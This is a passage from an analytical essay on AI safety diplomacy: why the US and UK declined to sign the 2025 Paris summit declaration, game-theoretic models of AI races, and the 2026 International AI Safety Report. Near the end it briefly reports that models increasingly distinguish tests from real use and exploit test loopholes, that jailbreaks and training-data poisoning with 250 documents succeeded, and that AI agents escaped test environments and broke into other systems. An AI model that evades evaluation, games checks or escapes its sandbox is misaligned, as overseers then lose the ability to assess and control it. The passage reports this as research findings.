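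People who cared about safety also criticized the Paris summit. Kraus counts it as part of a general retreat from safety and quotes one pundit's nickname for it, the "Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit". A government's refusal to sign the declaration is not evidence that it rejected safety, because it could have objected that the text contained too little about danger or too much about inclusion and the environment.

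### Who signed

Press accounts differ on the number of signatories. *UK just ‘didn't agree' with parts of AI summit declaration, minister says* (Figueiredo and Hersey, 2025) gives 58 countries, the Law Gazette gives 60 national governments, and Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit* gives 61 countries.

Fifty-eight countries signed the Paris summit declaration. The official copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada lists 60 signatories, but the last two are the European Union and the African Union Commission. The French president's office also numbered 58 states in its first release, on 11 February, but it listed Estonia twice and so named only 57. The missing country was Cambodia, which appears in the Canadian copy. Cambodia may have signed late, since *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (Business Recorder, 2025) reported that the French had said more countries could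 still join. The 15 organisations also listed in the first release, including the OECD and the AI company Hugging Face, may have added to the confusion over the number.

Support was less spontaneous than the total of 58 countries suggests. The 27 EU member states among them had unanimously approved the EU's endorsement of the text on 6 February, four days before the summit opened, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025). The Council treated the text as non-binding.

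Twenty-four of the 30 countries with a member on the scientific report's panel signed in Paris. The other six were Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, Britain and the United States. The press concentrated on Britain and the United States. A country's absence from the list does not by itself show that its government refused, but the American and British governments both attended and confirmed that they had not signed.

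### The American refusal

The United States did not give its reasons for refusing, according to the Law Gazette. The best evidence of its thinking is Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit on 11 February, although he never mentioned the declaration. Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025) has the full transcript.

Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. His main points were that the United States would keep its lead in AI and be the partner of choice for other countries, that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, that AI had to remain free of "ideological bias", and that it should create jobs for American workers. He said the future of AI would be won by building power plants and chip factories, not by "hand-wringing about safety".

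He was most specific in criticising the EU's rules on online content and data protection. He said that America "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments putting more pressure on its technology companies. He also distrusted large companies that ask for safety rules, because such rules may protect them from smaller competitors.

That last argument could hold even if AI were very dangerous, since a company can ask for a sensible rule for selfish reasons. Bengio's team had described the opposite problem, that competition tempts developers to cut corners on safety. A leading model is very expensive to develop but cheap to supply to each extra user, so the company in front can capture much of the market. Both problems can exist at once, since a large company might support rules that its smaller rivals can't afford to follow and still test its own models too little.

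Vance also warned against working with authoritarian governments, which he accused of exporting cheap, subsidised technology to get into other countries' information systems. DW linked the warning to DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up that had released a powerful free model the month before. Shares in the American chipmaker Nvidia had then fallen by 17 per cent. Rivalry with China clearly concerned the administration, but it does not explain the refusal very well. The general argument that competition forbids states to sign hardly applies to a declaration that would not have slowed any American company down or helped a Chinese one.

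The declaration's wording is a more likely obstacle. The United States reportedly questioned it at the time, including the references to "sustainable and inclusive" AI (The Independent, *AI communique did not reflect UK’s stance on ‘opportunity and security’*, 2025). Kraus notes that some Republicans regard "AI safety" as a cover for left-wing social policy. In July 2025 the administration's AI Action Plan recommended removing misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from a federal guide to managing AI risks. The Paris declaration touches on all three in its passages on information integrity, the environment, and inclusion and gender equality. It also commits the signatories to a global dialogue at the United Nations, which is unlikely to have appealed to an administration that distrusted international governance.

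Near the end of his speech, Vance conceded that his approach did not mean that "all concerns about safety go out the window". He also accepted international rules, provided that they helped AI to develop. These remarks leave room for some cooperation on safety. Even so, the speech is stronger evidence than the missing signature that the administration had little will to accept limits on AI, because Vance argued openly against such limits, whereas the declaration contained none. In *Emergency blog post*, the policy researcher Brundage found some of the speech's main themes, such as the warnings against overregulation, roughly as people had expected, but he wrote the post to discuss the more surprising parts.

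Neither Vance nor the British government cited disagreement among scientists as a reason for refusing to sign the declaration in Paris. Vance did not argue that the evidence of danger was too weak to act on, and Britain complained that the declaration dealt with too little of the danger.

### The British refusal

The British government gave reasons quite different from Vance's. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament on 26 February, Vallance (2025) said that the government had agreed with much of the declaration but felt it did not provide "enough practical clarity on global governance" or sufficiently address harder questions about national security.

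The complaint about national security is accurate. The Paris text mentions neither cybersecurity nor biotechnology, which governments had named at Bletchley as areas of particular concern. Part of the gap was deliberate, though. A footnote limits the declaration to civil uses of AI, in line with earlier summits, so Britain could hardly have expected it to cover military ones.

The complaint about governance is less convincing. The declaration is vague on the subject, but so were the Bletchley and Seoul texts, which Britain had signed. If anything, the Paris text is a little more specific, because it names the United Nations dialogue and scientific panel that its signatories wanted to create.

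British ministers also had trouble saying what they would have changed. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, found it "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Vallance mentioned no amendments when he answered the parliamentary question about whether the government intended to suggest any. In April Baroness Kramer, a Liberal Democrat, asked him in the House of Lords which words the government had wanted to remove. He offered to write to her with the details, as Parallel Parliament's *AI* (2025) records. When another peer raised the matter in July, the minister Twycross (2025) repeated the reasons from February almost word for word.

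Many people suspected that Britain was following the United States, and Figueiredo and Hersey reported this speculation on the day of the refusal. Queen Mary University of London's *The UK in the AI regulation debate* adds that many saw the refusal as a reversal, because the governing Labour Party had previously planned to regulate AI. A Downing Street spokesman said "This isn't about the US", and Alex Norris, a minister, also denied that Britain was following the US, according to LBC's *Refusal to sign AI declaration* (2025). These denials are weak evidence, because a government that had followed Washington would probably have denied it too.

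The agreements Britain did sign in Paris are better evidence. Twycross mentions agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity. Sustainability was one of the themes the Americans had reportedly objected to, so Britain was not simply copying their position.

After the summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This is consistent with both readings of the refusal, since the government had found the declaration lacking on security and Vance had attacked existing policy on bias and free speech.

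The most plausible account combines the two readings. Britain probably did think the declaration was weak on security, but it had signed vague texts before, so that alone does not explain its refusal. This time, the United States was refusing as well. If Washington had signed, Britain would have been the only major Western AI power to stay out, and it would have quarrelled with France over a text it mostly agreed with. With the Americans out, signing risked some irritation in Washington, and refusing was much less awkward. This is an inference from circumstances, and Britain had also changed its governing party since Seoul, which could explain some of the difference.

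In Britain, the fact-checking charity Full Fact argued in *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025) that the refusal undermined the country's credibility. The government was willing to accept this criticism in February 2025, but it had not turned against international texts on AI in general. It endorsed the declaration of the next summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, and signed a further text that November.

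## The economic argument against signing

People usually explain refusals like those in Paris by economic competition. On this view, AI is a race, and a country that accepts limits will lose to one that doesn't. The argument comes from debates about bans. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. Superintelligence here means AI that greatly exceeds human ability at almost everything. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington, objected that if the United States stopped alone it would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) quote this in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* as an example of the view they want to challenge.

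A scientific report bans nothing, so the argument needs an extra step before it applies to one. Written out in full, it has five premises:

1. The country that leads in AI gains a great deal.
2. Safety rules slow down a country that accepts them.
3. Rivals that stay outside the rules gain from the delay.
4. Signing a text, even one without legal force, makes such rules more likely.
5. The gains from racing are larger than the shared risk it creates.

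A government deciding whether to back a report has to consider the fourth premise, while one deciding whether to accept a binding limit can ignore it because the limit has already been proposed.

### What a lead is worth

The United States puts far more into AI than China does, but its best models are only slightly better.

| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the computing power of the 500 largest AI supercomputers, 2025 | about 75% | about 15% |
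| Private investment in AI, 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion |
| Notable AI models released, 2025 | 50 | 30 |
| Score of the best model on the Arena leaderboard, March 2026 | 1,503 | 1,464 |

The shares of computing power come from the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), published in July. They match those in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). Epoch AI, a research group that helped to compile the data, dates them to May 2025, more than a year before the UN report was published. According to the website *US vs China*, the underlying data cover only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's computing clusters by performance. The investment figures are also from *US vs China*, which takes them from Stanford University's AI Index, and they exclude government spending. The count of models is from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*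 (2026).

On Arena, people compare the answers of two models and pick the better one. The Next Web (2026) reports the scores in the table. A lead of 39 points on the Elo scale means that people would prefer the American model in about 56 of 100 comparisons, which is a small advantage for 23 times the private investment.

The American lead in revenue is much larger. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Companies are also building as if they expect much more growth. If the trends in the supercomputer data continue, the largest system in 2030 will have two million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts of power.

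This is good evidence that companies profit from leading in AI. It is weaker evidence that countries gain from leading, because a country with the skills and institutions to use AI can benefit from systems built elsewhere. The case for countries is stronger if governments care about relative power. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models a country's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. A government that thinks this way will value even a narrow lead and see a rival's progress as a loss.

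### What rules cost, and who gains from the delay

Much of the evidence that safety rules slow a country down comes from people who would have to follow them. According to Kraus, Cédric O, a co-founder of Mistral and former French minister, warned in 2023 that the EU's AI Act "could kill Mistral" if compliance cost too much. European governments share some of this concern. In 2026 the EU postponed the Act's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

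O had a financial interest in lighter rules, and he was making a forecast. The EU regulated general-purpose models anyway, and in June 2026 France invited Mistral's executives, among others, to meet the G7 leaders. The company evidently survived the rules, though this doesn't show that they were cheap.

The cost also depends on the rule. Under an American executive order of June 2026, developers may voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before its release. If that were compulsory, it would delay a release by a month at most, and by less if the company was still doing its own tests. A limit on research would cause a longer delay. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses the best human scientists. A company that uses half its computing power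 for research gets through this period in 18 months. If it uses a quarter, it needs about 22 months. Halving that share adds only about four months because computing power keeps growing, so the slower company has more of it when it reaches the later stages. Gan's numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates of any real company's progress.

China might well catch up with the United States in model quality within four months, since the two countries are so close, but it is much less likely to catch up in hardware. Epoch AI expects China's Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1 per cent in 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. A short delay would therefore be less risky for the United States than the Arena scores suggest.

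Whether China is racing to build superintelligence is also disputed. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) observes that so far only Washington seems to be promoting the idea of such a race. Against this, the American Enterprise Institute had noted that Alibaba's chief executive announced a roadmap towards superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. That is a company's plan, though, not government policy. A rival that is behind may also have less reason to take risks. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of races between states, finds that when the two sides are only moderately hostile, the one behind does not use a risky technology unless it catches up.

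### A game between two states

Whether the gains from racing outweigh the shared risk depends on how large the risk is, as a simple game with invented numbers shows. Two states each choose to restrain their AI development or to race. If both restrain, each gets 3. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 1. Racing is also dangerous, so each state that races inflicts an expected loss, d, on both of them. A state's payoffs are then as follows.

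| | The other restrains | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| **It restrains** | 3 | −d |
| **It races** | 5 − d | 1 − 2d |

If the other state restrains, racing pays as long as 5 − d is more than 3, which means that d is below 2. If the other state races, racing pays as long as 1 − 2d is more than −d, which means that d is below 1. There are three cases:

- **d below 1.** Racing pays whatever the other state does. With d at 0.5, both race and get 0, although both would have had 3 if they had restrained. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and it is the case that the economic argument assumes.
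- **d between 1 and 2.** Each state wants to race only if the other does not. With d at 1.5, a lone racer gets 3.5, which is better than 3. But a state whose rival is already racing gets −1.5 by restraining and −2 by joining in. Each would like to convince the other that it is going to race regardless. There is also an equilibrium in which each restrains with probability d − 1, or half the time when d is 1.5.
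- **d above 2.** Restraint pays whatever the other state does. With d at 2.5, even a lone racer gets only 2.5.

In all three cases the two states do best together if both restrain, but they may not do so because a racer receives the whole prize and suffers only half of the damage it causes. Gan separates these two causes for companies. In his scenario three companies race through a period that would last 69 months under a common rule, and racing raises the chance of catastrophe from about 4 to 75 per cent. Removing the contest for the prize before the other cause would close more than 90 per cent of that gap. Averaged over both orders of removal, the contest accounts for 65 per cent of the gap. This supports the economic argument about binding limits. Gan also finds that restraint by one company alone achieves much less than a rule for all of them.

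A scientific report can change what governments believe about d, though it cannot change the prize. Suppose a catastrophe would reduce each state's payoff in the game by 20. Then d is 1 if one state's racing has a 5 per cent chance of causing it, and 2 if the chance is 10 per cent. A government that believes the chance is 4 per cent will race. If a report raises that estimate to 12 per cent, the government will restrain itself even if its rival races.

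If the report convinces only one of the two governments, that government will hold back and the other will race and take the prize. This is a good reason to write the report internationally, because each government then knows that the other has seen the same evidence. Both governments may also be only partly persuaded. If they move from 4 to 7 per cent, d rises from 0.8 to 1.4 and they end up in the middle case, where each hopes that the other will be the one to hold back. And since the International AI Safety Report records so much disagreement, a government could be less worried after reading it than before.

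*Some Simple Economics of AGI* suggests that governments might not act as if d were large, because a rival's domination is an immediate threat while losing control of AI is a prospective one. Researchers are more worried than this would suggest. Roussel and colleagues cite a survey of over 2,700 of them in which between 38 and 51 per cent, depending on the question, put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10 per cent or more. A survey of researchers doesn't show whether governments believe that d is large.

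### When restraint depends on trust

In the game above, a second racer adds as much danger as the first. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) instead assume that the danger depends only on how far the more advanced of two companies is above a safety threshold, which rises steadily as safety research advances. A company that is behind therefore adds no danger. When the hazard is low, racing is the only equilibrium, and when it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium. In between, the companies may either both race or both keep to a safe pace, and each outcome is stable once they expect it. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

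*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game to study this problem. If players can only be always safe or always unsafe, unsafe development is the only equilibrium when the maximum chance of disaster is below about 52 per cent, and safe development is the only one above about 92 per cent. Either can persist in between. These thresholds are very high because a lone unsafe player gets about twice what two safe players get each. If real prizes were that large, the risk as ordinarily estimated would be too low to stop a race.

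*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence is so dangerous that each state is better off holding back if the other does. A second set of invented payoffs illustrates this. Each state gets 5 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. A state that thinks the other will hold back with probability p expects 5p from holding back and 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, from racing. Holding back is therefore at least as good as racing if p is 50 per cent or more. At 60 per cent it yields 3 against 2.6 for racing, and at 40 per cent 2 against 2.4.

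In this version, neither state wants to cheat, and each races only because it fears the other will, so anything that makes restraint more credible is valuable. A signature could therefore matter in principle even if it binds nobody. But in the earlier example, backing a report moved an observer's estimate only from 50 per cent to about 51, which would change the decision only of a government that was almost exactly undecided.

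Roussel and colleagues work out when each kind of game applies. In their model, two states either race, with a 15 per cent chance that the winner loses control of its AI, or pause and avoid that danger. They measure the harm from losing control against the value of winning safely, which they set at 1. The first case they model has two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest where small differences in capability matter a lot. Pausing is then the best reply to a rival that pauses if the harm is above about 1.6, and to a rival that races only if it is above about 8.9. Between those values the states have the trust problem. If the loser would keep 30 per cent of the prize, the two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. If the outcome of the race is less predictable, they fall to about 0.8 and 2.2.

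A state that believes it is in a tight race for a decisive prize will stop alone only if it is very afraid, but it needs much less fear to stop together with its rival. Roussel and colleagues think that governments' fear is growing, citing the Bletchley Declaration and the new safety institutes. That evidence dates mostly from 2023 and 2024, and they treat signing the declaration as a sign of fear, although signing required very little. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for the ban.

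### What rivals know about each other

In the best-known model of an AI race, more information can make disaster more likely, which is surprising if fear of the other side drives the race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise there is a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams, so at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

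Suppose first that no team knows any capabilities, including its own. With n teams, each has a 1/n chance of winning. If a team lowers its safety s by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ, and winning is worth s × e more than losing. But lowering s also makes a disaster more likely in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. Balancing the gain against the loss, each team chooses s = µ/(en), or full safety if that figure is above 1. With two teams and µ = e = 1, each chooses s = 1/2, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent.

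The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive give these chances of disaster for two teams with µ = 1:

| What the teams know | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% |

In both columns, the risk is lowest when teams don't know their own or each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and teams that know they are nearly level neglect safety to get ahead. Lower enmity reduces the risk in every row. More teams usually increase it. With five teams at full enmity, the risk is 80 per cent under ignorance and 83 per cent otherwise.

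The team with the best score always wins in this model, which is unrealistic. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, so a lead only improves a state's odds, by an amount that depends on a number called decisiveness. In the paper's main example, full public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only if decisiveness is above about 6. At that level, a lead of 0.1 on a capability scale from 0 to 1.44 gives a 65 per cent chance of winning. In less decisive races public knowledge is safer, because states that learn they are far apart compete less.

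Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the race to build long-range missiles. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the Americans built quickly to catch up. In 1961 they learned that they had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Accurate information might have prevented that build-up. But the launch of Sputnik in October 1957 sped up the race to build satellites, because it showed the Americans that they were just behind. President Eisenhower then accelerated a satellite programme to which he had given low priority.

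These results are a reason for caution about publishing who is ahead, as the Arena leaderboard does every day, but not for avoiding a report on AI's dangers. In both models the players already know exactly how much risk they add by cutting safety, so neither model covers what happens when players learn from a scientific report that the risk is larger than they thought. These one-off games also leave out a drawback of secrecy. Fudenberg and Koh find that a safe pace is harder to sustain when companies can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, because a company can build up a bigger lead before its rival responds.

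### Agreements that nobody can enforce

Courts enforce contracts between companies, but states have no such court, so an agreement between states lasts only if each prefers to stay in it. With environmental agreements, each country benefits from the others' efforts and is tempted to leave the work to them. The economist Scott Barrett studied this problem in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) and concluded that such agreements can achieve little when many countries share a resource.

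*The economics of international agreements*, Barrett's report for the FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, gives an example of ten identical countries that can cut pollution. Without an agreement, each cuts 40 units and has a net benefit of 3,800, for a total benefit of 38,000. If all ten cooperated, each would cut 400 units and the total benefit would be 200,000. But any one of them could then leave and get 32,600 instead of 20,000. Countries keep leaving until only three are left. Those three cut 120 units each and get 4,600 each, while the seven outside get 6,200 each. A fourth would get only 5,600 by joining, so it stays out. The total benefit is then 57,200, so the agreement achieves about 12 per cent of the improvement that full cooperation would bring.

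Barrett found that the number of stable signatories depends on the problem and can range from none to all. But in the models he compared, many countries sign only when full cooperation would achieve little more than each country acting alone. He asked whether the 1992 climate and biodiversity conventions, which about 150 countries had signed, achieved cooperation or merely recorded what those countries would have done anyway. The same question applies to the Bletchley Declaration and to the statement that 58 countries signed in Paris.

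AI may be an easier case than pollution in one respect, because so few countries have the computing power to build frontier models that an agreement between two of them would cover most of the danger. In Barrett's example, two countries on their own would both sign. But Barrett (1998) cautions in *A Theory of International Co-operation* that for some problems even three countries are too many. His example also assumes identical countries, whereas the United States has five times China's share of the largest supercomputers, so the two would give up very different amounts under a common limit on computing power.

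### From a signature to a rule

All these models concern limits that would slow AI development. Signing a report changes the payoffs only if it later leads to such a limit.

Some evidence suggests that informal promises can lead to more formal commitments. The G7 adopted a code of conduct for AI developers in 2023, and Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, said it was "built heavily upon" promises that companies had already made to the White House. In autumn 2024, less than a year after Bletchley, the United States was among the first to sign the Council of Europe's treaty on AI. Kraus reports both cases. But the code was voluntary too, and the United States sought to exempt private companies from the treaty.

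Most policy after Bletchley moved away from binding limits on AI. Britain kept delaying its AI bill, Congress considered banning most state AI laws in 2025, and the EU postponed part of its AI Act, which it had been working on before anyone signed at Bletchley. Nobody can know whether there would have been even fewer rules without the signatures, but this record gives governments little reason to fear that signing a report will lead to binding limits.

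Governments may still fear that signing will lead to regulation. The Trump administration complained in its AI Action Plan that too many international efforts had "advocated for burdensome regulations". Even if signing does lead to rules, competition is a reason to refuse only if those rules would be one-sided. In the first game with d at 0.5, both states race and get 0. A rule that bound only the signatory would give it −0.5, while a rule that bound both would give each 3. Signing would then be worthwhile if more than one in seven of the resulting rules also bound the rival. A government that expects its rival to cheat will estimate that share at close to zero, so the case for signing depends heavily on whether anyone could check compliance.

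The economic argument is a poor explanation of how governments have treated safety reports. China competes with the United States in AI and has much less computing power, yet it signed in Paris and was among the 29 countries that nominated panel members for the 2026 report by Bengio and colleagues. China may welcome rules that slow the leader because it is behind, but by the same reasoning the United States should have refused to sign in 2023, when it was further ahead.

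A better version of the reply is that governments cooperate less as a race tightens, as Armstrong and colleagues would predict. In May 2023 American models led Chinese ones by 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points on major benchmarks, according to The Next Web. In February 2025, the month of the Paris summit, a DeepSeek model briefly matched the best American one. The timing fits, but the United States had also just changed presidents, and one case is not enough to separate the two causes. The Biden administration also competed hard, tightening controls on chip exports to China, yet it signed at Bletchley and Seoul and agreed with China on limiting AI in nuclear decisions. The Trump administration does not avoid non-binding texts in general either. In June 2026 it signed a statement on AI and growth with 34 other countries.

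Britain signed in 2023 and 2024, refused in February 2025 and signed again in 2026. Its position in the AI race did not reverse twice in that time, so competition alone is a poor explanation for why its decision did.

France provides the clearest evidence because it faced a binding rule and a non-binding text at about the same time. In late 2023 it signed the Bletchley Declaration but opposed binding rules for general-purpose models in the AI Act, arguing that European companies needed room to compete. It has since continued to sign such declarations while investing heavily in AI. Epoch AI lists a one-gigawatt campus planned in France for 2028, with close to 500,000 chips and Mistral as a user. Competition led France to resist a rule that might have slowed Mistral down, but gave it no reason to refuse a declaration that could not. The same is true of signing a scientific report, unless a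 government believes that its signature will lead to binding rules.

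## 2025 to early 2026: the second report appears without American backing

The second full edition of the International AI Safety Report came out on 3 February 2026 with the backing of 29 countries, one fewer than the first because the United States did not back it. Less than three weeks later, the American government endorsed a declaration on AI in New Delhi, together with China, Britain and more than 80 other countries. Neither text would have slowed an American company, so the economic argument does not explain why the United States backed the declaration but not the report.

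### What Washington objected to

The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. In the introduction, the administration described a race for "global dominance" in AI and predicted that whoever had the largest AI ecosystem would set the world's standards. It also promised to monitor for "emerging and unforeseen risks from AI". CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025) reprints the introduction with comments from the think tank's researchers.

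In the diplomacy section, one of the plan's three parts, the administration complained about burdensome regulation promoted by international efforts, vague "codes of conduct" that clashed with American values, and Chinese companies trying to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) quotes the passage. None of these complaints fits the International AI Safety Report well. Bengio's team proposes no regulation or code of conduct and sets no technical standards. China has a member on the panel, but it already had one when the United States joined.

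The administration planned to counter Chinese influence by taking part in international AI bodies. The law firm Steptoe read the AI Action Plan as a call for robust American participation, because China might otherwise fill the gap. GovCIO's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance* likewise says the administration intended to argue vigorously for the American approach inside those bodies. Chatham House's *Trump’s AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) found that opposition to Chinese influence recurs throughout the plan, particularly where it deals with international organisations. Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines* notes that Beijing published its own Global AI Governance Action Plan three days after the American one. On this reasoning, the United States should have stayed on any panel that had a Chinese member.

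Officials soon took a harder line than the plan, including at the UN Security Council that September. The White House's chief technology adviser gave the fullest statement of their opposition to international governance in New Delhi on 20 February 2026. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) told governments that "we totally reject global governance of AI". He argued that AI governance has to be local because it should serve particular people's needs, and that bureaucracies and centralised control would hold the technology back. He also complained that the UN's new dialogue on AI maintained "a general atmosphere of fear".

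Kratsios accepted some rules but preferred them to cover particular uses and sectors. He said that Americans would not adopt AI unless they trusted it, and that the administration wanted a national framework to protect children, workers and intellectual property. This approach is sensible for many harms, since a national health regulator is better placed than a UN committee to deal with a chatbot that gives bad medical advice. It is much less so for a pathogen or a cyberattack, which can start in one country and cause harm in another.

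Kratsios also advised governments to stay out of international efforts that were "purely symbolic" or that took away their "national self-determination". Taken literally, this rules out almost any agreement, since an agreement is symbolic unless it requires something of a government, and any requirement limits what the government can decide for itself. Better evidence can reduce scientific disagreement, but a government could accept every finding in the International AI Safety Report and still reject global governance on Kratsios's grounds.

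### Two updates between the yearly editions

The first edition already needed a note on newer results when it appeared. In October 2025 the UK government published a Key Update, a short report on the most important developments since January. Bengio wrote in its foreword that AI was moving "too quickly for a single yearly publication to keep pace". A second Key Update followed in November.

The October update covers capabilities. Developers had found that they could train a model to work through problems in steps by rewarding it for correct answers, and could then let it use more computing power on hard questions. One measure of the result is how long a person would need for the programming tasks that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. In a year, that time had risen from 18 minutes to more than two hours. It had doubled every four to five months, so a reader who relied on one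 edition until the next came out would have a figure almost seven times too low.

Scores on other tests also rose quickly. In early 2024 the best models answered less than 5 per cent of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from more than 100 subjects. By August 2025 they answered about 26 per cent. They also solved more than 60 per cent of the problems in a collection of real software faults, up from 41 per cent in late 2024. Bengio's team warned against reading too much into this result, because models had apparently memorised some of the problems. On another programming test, designed to prevent memorisation, the best model solved 53 per cent of the medium-difficulty problems and none of the hard ones.

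The November update, also from the UK government, deals with safeguards. Attackers who used specially written inputs to get past a model's safeguards succeeded about half the time within ten attempts. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, a chance of only about 7 per cent would be enough to produce that result. Researchers had found that 250 malicious documents in a model's training data could be enough to plant a hidden flaw, whatever the size of the model. Models whose weights anyone can download were less than a year behind the best closed ones, and users needed fewer than 100 examples to reverse some of the techniques meant to make such models forget dangerous knowledge.

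Neither update has a foreword by a minister, and neither came out for a summit. Both describe a panel with representatives from 30 countries.

### What the second edition found

More than 100 experts contributed to the February 2026 edition. Twenty-nine countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN each nominated a panel member. The writers used evidence published before December 2025.

Bengio and colleagues found that AI had continued to improve, especially in mathematics, programming and working without supervision. Performance was still "jagged". A model that could answer expert-level science questions might miscount the objects in a picture or fail to recover from a basic mistake in a long task. Agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. (The two-hour figure in the October update is higher because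 it requires success only half the time.) Bengio and colleagues thought progress by 2030 could plausibly slow down, continue at the same rate or accelerate dramatically, for example if AI began to speed up AI research.

The evidence on cyberattacks had grown a great deal. In one competition an AI agent identified 77 per cent of the vulnerabilities in real software, and criminals and state-linked attackers were using AI in their operations. Nobody could yet tell whether attackers or defenders would benefit more.

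Several companies had released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice develop biological weapons. The companies had in effect resolved the evidence dilemma for themselves by taking precautions before they knew whether the danger was real.

Bengio's team still judged that current systems lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control. But it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests. Testers might therefore miss a dangerous capability, which makes the team's judgment somewhat less reassuring.

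AI had no measurable effect on total employment, though demand for early-career workers seemed to be falling in some occupations exposed to AI, such as writing. At least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week. AI companion apps had tens of millions of users, a small share of whom showed signs of increasing loneliness.

The second International AI Safety Report found that several imperfect safeguards work better together than any one of them alone, but it recommended no law. A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, filter what it produces and monitor how people use it, so that one safeguard may catch what another misses. Most of these safeguards remained voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had begun to require some of them by law.

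Parts of the report were out of date within the year. It treated the gold-medal results at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad as a notable advance, but in July 2026 two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced perfect scores. In November Anthropic reported that its Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam with tools. By then leading models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, compared with the half hour given in the report. Anthropic and OpenAI also later disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and broken into other systems. Those incidents fell far short of a future in which nobody can regain control, but they made the report's brief dismissal of that risk for "current systems" inadequate.

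### How the American name disappeared

The January 2025 edition by Bengio lists Saif M. Khan of the Department of Commerce as the American panel member. The Biden administration had chosen him, and the text was finished before Donald Trump took office, so his listing is not evidence about the new government. The July 2025 list names a different official from the same department, Abby Warren, so the Trump administration still had a representative on the panel about five months after it refused to sign in Paris.

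Of the 30 countries, only the United States is missing from the list in the 2026 edition. If the count of 30 in the November update was current, the United States left the list between that update and 3 February. The date is uncertain because a country could be counted without having an active member. In July the British government included Australia and the Philippines in the 30 while it was still waiting for them to nominate anyone.

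Bengio confirmed on the day of publication that the United States had commented on earlier drafts and then declined to sign the final version. The Department of Commerce did not answer a request for comment. Bengio's account fits the lists, and he had no obvious reason to invent it, but it does not show who in Washington made the decision or why.

The wording of the new edition makes the loss easy to overlook. The updates referred to 30 countries plus three organisations. The 2026 edition refers to "over 30 countries and international organisations". This is accurate, since 29 countries and three organisations make 32, but a quick reader could easily take it to mean more than 30 countries. Bengio and colleagues give the number of countries as 29 on Bengio's website.

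The press release, PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), has the same phrase. A revised release, Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), followed within two days and kept the phrase. It added a link to the report and a quotation from India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, but corrected nothing about who backed the report. Neither version mentions the United States.

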